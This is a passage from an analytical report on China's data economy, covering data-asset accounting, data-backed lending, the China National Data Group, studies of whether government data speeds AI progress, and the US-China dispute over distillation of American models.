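China also has a large black market in personal data. The academy describes thieves who use malware and stolen passwords, and employees who look up customers' details and sell them. A secure space would leave fewer copies to steal, but a national platform connecting many sources would be a much more attractive target than any one of them. The group has some expertise in the rules, since one of its deputy general managers, Hu Xiao, used to head the internet regulator's data bureau, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. But the group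 does not seem to have explained how individuals could refuse to have their phone or power records used.

### Data on the balance sheet

Chinese officials have also tried to encourage trade in data by having companies treat it as an asset. A Finance Ministry rule that took effect on 1 January 2024 allows a company to put data on its balance sheet if it controls the data, expects to benefit from it and can measure what it cost. Data the company uses itself counts as an intangible asset, like a patent, and data it holds for sale counts as inventory.

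Suppose the factory spends 500,000 yuan on cleaning and labeling its pictures of metal parts. If it treats the money as an ordinary expense, this year's profit falls by 500,000 yuan. If it books the dataset as an asset with a five-year life, it deducts only 100,000 yuan a year, so this year's profit is 400,000 yuan higher, even though the factory has the same pictures and the same cash in both cases.

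Listed companies have been slow to use the rule. The table's first row comes from the rating agency Shanghai Brilliance, as 环球网 reported, the second comes from the academy, and the third is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's count.

| Date | Listed firms with booked data | Total (billion yuan) | Average per firm (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 53 | | |
| End of 2024 | 100 | 2.164 | 21.6 |
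| December 2025 | 136 | 3.8 | 27.9 |

In September 2024, data made up 0.02 percent of the 53 firms' total assets. At the end of that year, the 100 firms were less than 2 percent of all listed companies. The three phone companies accounted for 1.366 billion yuan, or 63 percent of the 100 firms' total. The academy gives their share as 44.38 percent, which does not fit its own figures. The other 97 firms averaged about 8 million yuan each.

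The totals are small partly because the rule doesn't let companies go back and record as an asset money they had already treated as an expense, and partly because book value is based on cost. A phone company's location records may be extremely valuable, but they cost little to create because they are a by-product of running the network. A dataset that took years to label could have a higher book value even if nobody wants it. GEOVIS, a company that processes satellite images, offers 50 datasets and has listed products on five exchanges, yet its 2024 accounts show data resources of zero.

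Two national standards that took effect on 1 September 2026 should make the records tidier, as 每日经济新闻's *数据资产分类、登记有规可依 两项国家标准9月1日起施行* (2026) reported. The first sorts data assets into structured, semi-structured and unstructured data, with 15 subtypes. The second sets out how a company should register an asset, update the entry and remove it, in both its asset ledger and its accounts. These rules will help an auditor find a dataset, but they don't settle the harder question of what it is worth, since the factory's labeled pictures and a folder of blurred snapshots are both classed as unstructured data.

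Trading data is also in some tension with using it widely. A professor in Beijing told Stokols that he did not see how data could properly serve other purposes once it had become a tradable asset. His doubt is reasonable, because data is worth most to its owner when others have to pay for it.

### Borrowing against data

Once data is on the books, a company can try to borrow against it. By the end of March 2025, unlisted companies had used booked data in 112 financing deals worth 1.412 billion yuan, according to an incomplete count that the academy cites. The deals averaged about 12.6 million yuan, and the total includes credit lines that companies may not have drawn. Shanghai Brilliance saw the loans mainly as experiments by banks.

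A larger deal followed in April 2025 in Rugao, a city in Jiangsu, where Ping An Securities arranged 130 million yuan of securities backed by the city's transport and port data. The valuation model included how buyers would use the data, what it cost, what it might earn, and the prices of similar products.

Such a valuation depends heavily on the forecast of earnings, and few datasets have a sales record to base one on. Data that brings in 17 million yuan a year for ten years is worth about 131 million today at an interest rate of 5 percent. If it brings in 5 million a year, it is worth 39 million. (These earnings are invented, but the size of the gap is realistic.)

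The lender also has little protection if the borrower defaults. A bank can sell a repossessed truck, but data is harder to sell because another operator may already have a copy, and the bank may have no right to sell public data at all. The lender probably relies on the borrower's other income or hopes the local government will step in, with the data serving mainly as a reason to approve the loan.

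Chinese local governments long relied on land sales for revenue, and many have heavy debts. A city could transfer public data to a company it owns, which could then appraise the data, record it as an asset, and borrow against it. If the city is also the main buyer of the data, taxpayers would be repaying the loan. There is little sign of this on a large scale, and 1.4 billion yuan is very small compared with local government debt. The central government seems aware of the danger. Liu Liehong wrote in early 2025 that the NDA would promote data-backed finance "steadily" and regulate shareholders who contribute data to a company instead of cash, 环球网 reported.

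### Whether the group will open the market or crowd it out

By mid-2025 at least 27 provinces and autonomous regions had their own data groups, and there are now more than 100 local groups, according to Science and Technology Daily. A company that wants hospital or traffic data from the whole country may have to negotiate with dozens of them. A commentary in Beijing Daily compared the provincial groups to regional power grids and the new China National Data Group to the main grid that joins them. A buyer would connect once instead of going province by province.

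Supporters expect China National Data Group to help private firms. In excerpts China Daily published as *New group will help boost unified data market* (2026), a law professor and the head of a Shanghai trade association predicted lower barriers to valuable data. Sun Yi argued that collecting, buying and cleaning data centrally would cut the cost of training models for everyone. Wang Chunhui, a professor at Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the national company would build the foundations, local groups would develop local data, and private firms would create the applications. He also said short-term profit would not be the national company's first aim.

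Open criticism of the group within China is hard to find, which is not surprising so soon after a vice-premier launched it. But there are good reasons to worry for its private competitors. The group's registered business includes developing AI application software, 钛媒体 reported, which Wang expects it to leave to others. It also plans to sell datasets and to clean data for whole industries, as many private firms already do. The phone companies that own part of it sell cloud services and tokens. A private developer might therefore have to ask a company partly owned by a rival for the data it needs to compete with that rival.

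In 2002 China separated its power grids from most of its power stations, partly so that the owner of the wires could not favor its own plants. That reform created the two grid companies that now own a quarter of China National Data Group. Under the rules announced so far, however, the group will be free both to run data connections and to sell products over them.

The risk of crowding out private firms is smallest for public data. Few of them can get it today, state-owned operators already handle much of it, and the price caps apply. A national company that made it easier to buy would take little business from anyone. The risk is greater for finished datasets and AI software, where private suppliers exist and the group could undercut them with state capital and exclusive data. It is unclear whether the price caps would cover a product that combined public data with phone records.

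Local governments could also frustrate the plan. A province that has just set up its own data group, and perhaps borrowed against its data, has little reason to let a central company sell its best data. Poorer places may be more willing. Liu Yonggang, who heads the data bureau in Zhangjiakou, a city in Hebei, told Science and Technology Daily that he wanted to license valuable local data through the national platform. He said his city has computing power and data, while the central government has the platform and the rules.

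## Tests of whether more data speeds up AI

The new data group and the national dataset program are both based on the assumption that more and better data will give China better AI. Growth figures can't test that assumption, because cities with a lot of data also tend to have more programmers, richer customers and more computing power. Any of these could explain why their AI companies do well. A fair test would compare companies that got different amounts of data but were otherwise alike, or correct for the other differences.

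### Police cameras and commercial software

The best evidence comes from facial recognition. When a Chinese police department hires a company to analyze footage from its street cameras, the company gets video of the same faces from many angles. It can reuse the video, or an algorithm trained on it, in a commercial product such as a system that tracks shoppers through a store. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tests whether companies with access to more police video later released more commercial software.

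The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and matched them to a database of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. For 919 of the companies, the first contract came from a public security agency, usually a police department or a city surveillance office. Because the economists could not see how much video each agency shared, they estimated it using the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that local governments had bought by the date of the contract. They called a contract data-rich if the area was above the median on this measure and data-scarce if it was below. Of the 919 companies, 387 started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

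Chinese companies have to register new software with the industry ministry, so the economists could count each company's products. They sorted 13,000 products by hand into commercial, government and general-purpose software, then trained a program to sort the rest. The program identified the intended customer correctly about 72 percent of the time.

The economists compared how much each company's output changed, because companies with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital and had already released more software, so simply comparing the two groups after their contracts would have been misleading. Their regression controls for each company's starting level and for national effects in each half-year. It estimates how output changed after any first police contract, and how much more it changed if the contract was data-rich.

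| Time since first contract | Added commercial products, data-scarce contract | Further products if data-rich | Standard error of the further products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| 30 months | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 | 0.55 |

After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than they would have with data-scarce ones, or 20.2 percent of what companies had typically released before their first contract. The likely range is about 0.8 to 2.9 products, and at 18 months the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The same companies also released 2.9 more government products, so the police work did not simply pull programmers away from commercial projects.

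Companies with data-scarce contracts added 5.8 commercial products in three years, compared with 7.7 for companies with data-rich contracts. The difference between having a lot of police data and a little therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the 7.7 products.

The main risk to this finding is that better companies won the data-rich contracts. In the two years before the contracts, though, the two groups' output showed no clear difference in level or trend. Beraja and colleagues found a similar effect after accounting for each company's age, capital and earlier output, and for the contract's value, the tasks it required and the wealth of the area. To test whether political connections explained the effect, they dropped contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts in a company's home province, and the effect held. To test whether a police contract just advertises a company's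 quality, they looked only at subsidiaries whose parent had already won a government contract through another subsidiary, and the effect held there too.

This makes a causal interpretation fairly convincing, though cameras per resident only approximate the data that companies actually used. Product counts are also a crude measure of progress, although the result held for new products and major upgrades alone. Some companies' gains may have come partly at the expense of others. The economists note that giving data to selected firms could discourage others from entering the market.

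### From faces to language models

The contracts in the study end in 2019, before the release of ChatGPT and its Chinese competitors. Facial recognition was a good subject because companies had no close private substitute for police video. In the study's model, government data may have no effect if companies can easily replace it with private data. Developers of language models could collect trillions of words from the public web, so another archive of general text helps them much less than street video helped a facial recognition company.

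Police departments and shops also need almost the same skill from a model, which is matching faces, while a general chatbot gains little from highway records. The police contracts gave some companies data that their competitors lacked. Open data is available to everyone, so it could improve the whole industry's performance without creating a gap between companies that this kind of study could detect.

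For language models, developers can run a cleaner experiment by training the same design on different amounts of text. DeepMind researchers did this in 2022 with more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

error ≈ 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

Training on more text improves an AI model, but the gains shrink as the amount of text grows. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), doubling the text from 1.4 trillion to 2.8 trillion tokens lowers the error in predicting the next token from about 1.94 to 1.91. It also doubles the computing needed for training, so only a developer with enough chips can use the extra text. Because Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, a lack of general text may not be what holds them back.

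The formula assumes that the new text is as varied and useful as the old. It is of little use for predicting the effect of rare, specialized data such as pictures of cracked parts, where a few thousand good examples might make a large difference. Beraja and colleagues suggest that their result could apply to geospatial and health data, because governments hold so much of it. The Wenzhou eye hospital's records are a good example. The study therefore supports the medical part of the national dataset program more than the idea that government data will improve chatbots.

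### Pilot zones and open-data websites

In 2016 China set up eight national big data pilot zones, starting with Guizhou. The others covered the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region, the Pearl River Delta, Shanghai, Henan, Chongqing, Shenyang and Inner Mongolia. *政策驱动、数据要素集聚与企业关键数字技术创新* (Jiang Pingchuan and Zheng Mingbo, 2026) tests whether the zones made companies more inventive. It follows 4,036 listed companies from 2009 to 2022 and counts the invention patents granted to each in seven digital technologies, including AI, advanced chips and blockchain.

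The method compares the change inside the zones with the change elsewhere. Suppose companies in the zones went from 0.6 patents a year to 1.4, while companies elsewhere went from 0.5 to 1.0. The estimated effect would be 0.8 minus 0.5, or 0.3 patents a year. Comparing changes removes any permanent advantage the zones had, and subtracting the change elsewhere removes national growth. The estimate is right only if, without the zones, both groups of companies would have improved by the same amount.

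Jiang and Zheng estimated that the zones led to 0.306 more patents per company a year, about a third of the average of 0.901. But pilots tend to go to places that are already doing well, and these zones included Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The gap was 0.958 patents before adjusting for differences between companies and cities, so about two-thirds of it seems to have come from something other than the zones.

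The two groups of companies followed similar paths before 2016, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the effect of other changes that happened at the same time as the pilot zones. Deep learning was growing quickly in China around 2016, and a company in Beijing or Shenzhen could hire more AI researchers than one in a small inland city, with or without a pilot zone. The result was similar without Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, but Shenzhen and Guangzhou were still in the sample.

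The study also tried to imitate random selection by using terrain. Flat areas are easier to wire for the internet and were more likely to become zones. But they also tend to have more industry and bigger cities, so terrain could affect patents in other ways. Another method in the paper, which uses machine learning to handle complicated relationships among the control variables, gave an estimate of 0.874, nearly three times the main one. The study is therefore better evidence that patents rose than of how much. Even that evidence is weaker than the sample of 4,036 companies might suggest, because there were only eight zones, all dated to 2016.

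Jiang and Zheng also found that companies in the zones received more subsidies and tax relief, and a company with more cash can hire researchers and file patents without using any extra data. The gains were clear only for private companies. The evidence of a gain was weak in eastern China, and there was no clear effect in the central and western regions, which include Guizhou. This fits what happened in Guizhou, which gained data centers faster than the businesses that use them.

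City websites that publish government data allow a somewhat better comparison, because cities opened them in different years, so a single national event is less likely to distort the result. Yutong Liu (2026), in *Who gets connected?*, examined 337 cities from 2010 to 2023 and counted patents with applicants from more than one city. These joint patents rose by 18.4 percent after a city opened its website. The estimate fell to between 16 and 18 percent when Liu allowed for different trends in cities that were in other digital and innovation programs.

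Almost all of the gain went to cities that started with few partners elsewhere. Their joint patents rose by about 52 percent, while well-connected cities gained almost nothing. Liu suggests that official records help companies find and check partners in unfamiliar places. She had no records of who used the websites, though, and competent officials might both open a website and attract research. The patents also covered every kind of technology, not just AI. Even if her explanation is right, the websites helped by making partners easier to find and check, which is different from supplying data to train AI.

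If data itself drives innovation, better data should lead to more innovation, but the studies disagree on whether it does. Zheng Zhiqiang, He Jiali and Chen Yao (2025), in *公共数据开放与企业数字技术创新*, found more digital innovation where open data was of higher quality. Li Ronghua, Wang Jiaojiao and Zhang Lei (2025), in *公共数据开放的新质生产力效应*, found that the quality of the open-data website mattered, but found no clear effect yet from the quality of its data.

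In *公共数据开放对数字经济企业集聚的影响研究*, Yang Renfa and Jiang Can (2026) studied where digital companies cluster. Open data attracted them only to cities with good business conditions and high consumer spending, and opening data about public services had a negative effect. Publishing such data seems unlikely to drive software companies away, so that estimate probably reflects some other difference between the cities. The same may be true of some of the positive estimates.

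### What leading models learned from

The developers of China's leading models describe their engineering in detail but reveal much less about their training data. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 gives a total of 14.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba's May 2025 report on Qwen3 gives 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba used an earlier Qwen model to extract some of that text from PDF-style documents and other Qwen models to generate some of it. Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 gives 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge, including passages rephrased by a model.

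None of the three reports appears to name a state-backed dataset as a source of this text. This is weak evidence about what the developers used, because no report gives a full list of sources and copyright law gives developers a good reason not to publish one. State-backed laboratories had already released collections of Chinese text, and the web contains many government documents, so some public data almost certainly went into the models.

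The national program to build datasets can't have caused DeepSeek's breakthrough, which came first. DeepSeek released V3 two months before the NDA brought the ministries together to start building datasets. It then built R1 on top of V3. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes R1 as an efficient, near-frontier model that surprised the world. The program may have helped the models of late 2026, but showing that would require comparing models trained with and without its data, as with the Wenzhou hospital's data.

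### The dispute over American models

American officials instead attribute China's progress to distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international name of Zhipu.

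Distillation means training one model on another's output. A developer sends a strong model thousands of difficult questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. It can reuse each answer many times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this reuse attracted Chinese teams short of computing power, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The student model can learn selected skills from the teacher, though not all of its abilities, and is cheaper to run.

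China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) of the state-run Global Times reported that a spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and it is not illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, so a developer could be breaking a contract. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that collecting this output could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no firm commitment.

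Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found that training on American models' output was spreading from universities into industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate programming agents. These papers show that Chinese teams used American models' output quite openly, but not how much the largest Chinese models depend on it.

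A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since American officials want support for tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

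The amount of distilled data can't settle the argument, because a small set of excellent answers can teach a model a valuable way of working, especially after it has learned general knowledge from trillions of tokens of ordinary text. If each of the 10,750 examples had 2,000 tokens, at 4 bytes per token the whole set would take up about 86 megabytes. The average dataset in China's national program is more than 160,000 times larger. Developers could run a with-and-without test on the American answers too, but they have little reason to publish the result. If American companies manage to block the collection, that may provide a weaker test, because the progress of the six accused firms should then slow more than that of developers who never relied on it.

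If Washington is right, good data has helped Chinese AI a great deal, but it came from American models rather than Chinese hospitals, factories or government archives. According to the two insiders, data of any kind explains only part of the progress. In neither account did state-backed datasets contribute much. Distillation may still have added to China's own data industry, since AsiaOne also reported that Chinese companies were developing software to automate it and that specialist workers were preparing the material for training.

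### When AI creates the demand for data

AI can also make the data industry grow. The metal parts factory had little reason to pay for labeled pictures until it wanted an inspection system. Once the system is running, the factory must also pay to handle its corrections, logs and new pictures, so buying AI raises its spending on data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that open models, which anyone can download and run, make AI cheap enough to use across factories, logistics networks and robots. Each of these uses creates some of the same data work.

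The order of events in 2025 fits the idea that AI's success led to more data at least as well as the official view that more data speeds up AI. DeepSeek released R1 in January, and the number of high-quality datasets nearly tripled in the second half of the year. The success of language models may have persuaded companies and officials that their archives were worth cleaning up, though government targets and subsidies would have had a similar effect.

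Some of the link is also true by definition, because the institute counts token services and AI applications as part of the data industry. Selling more AI therefore raises the industry's output. At 1 yuan per million tokens, the rise in token use between 2025 and June 2026 would add about 2.4 percent to the 6.78 trillion yuan total over a full year, even without any new datasets.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that text models and general assistants earn little in China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Foreign customers may choose a Chinese model because it is cheap, so their payments could raise the measured output of China's data industry even if Chinese data gave the model no advantage.

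Yearly national totals can't show whether more data speeds up AI or more AI produces more data, because both would rise together in either case. The NDA's 32 new labeling cities could provide a better test if officials scored the applicants. Researchers could then compare cities that narrowly won a place with cities that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have been about equally promising beforehand. They would also need a better measure of results than patents or petabytes, such as how well local companies' models perform on the shared industry tests that the NDA plans to build.
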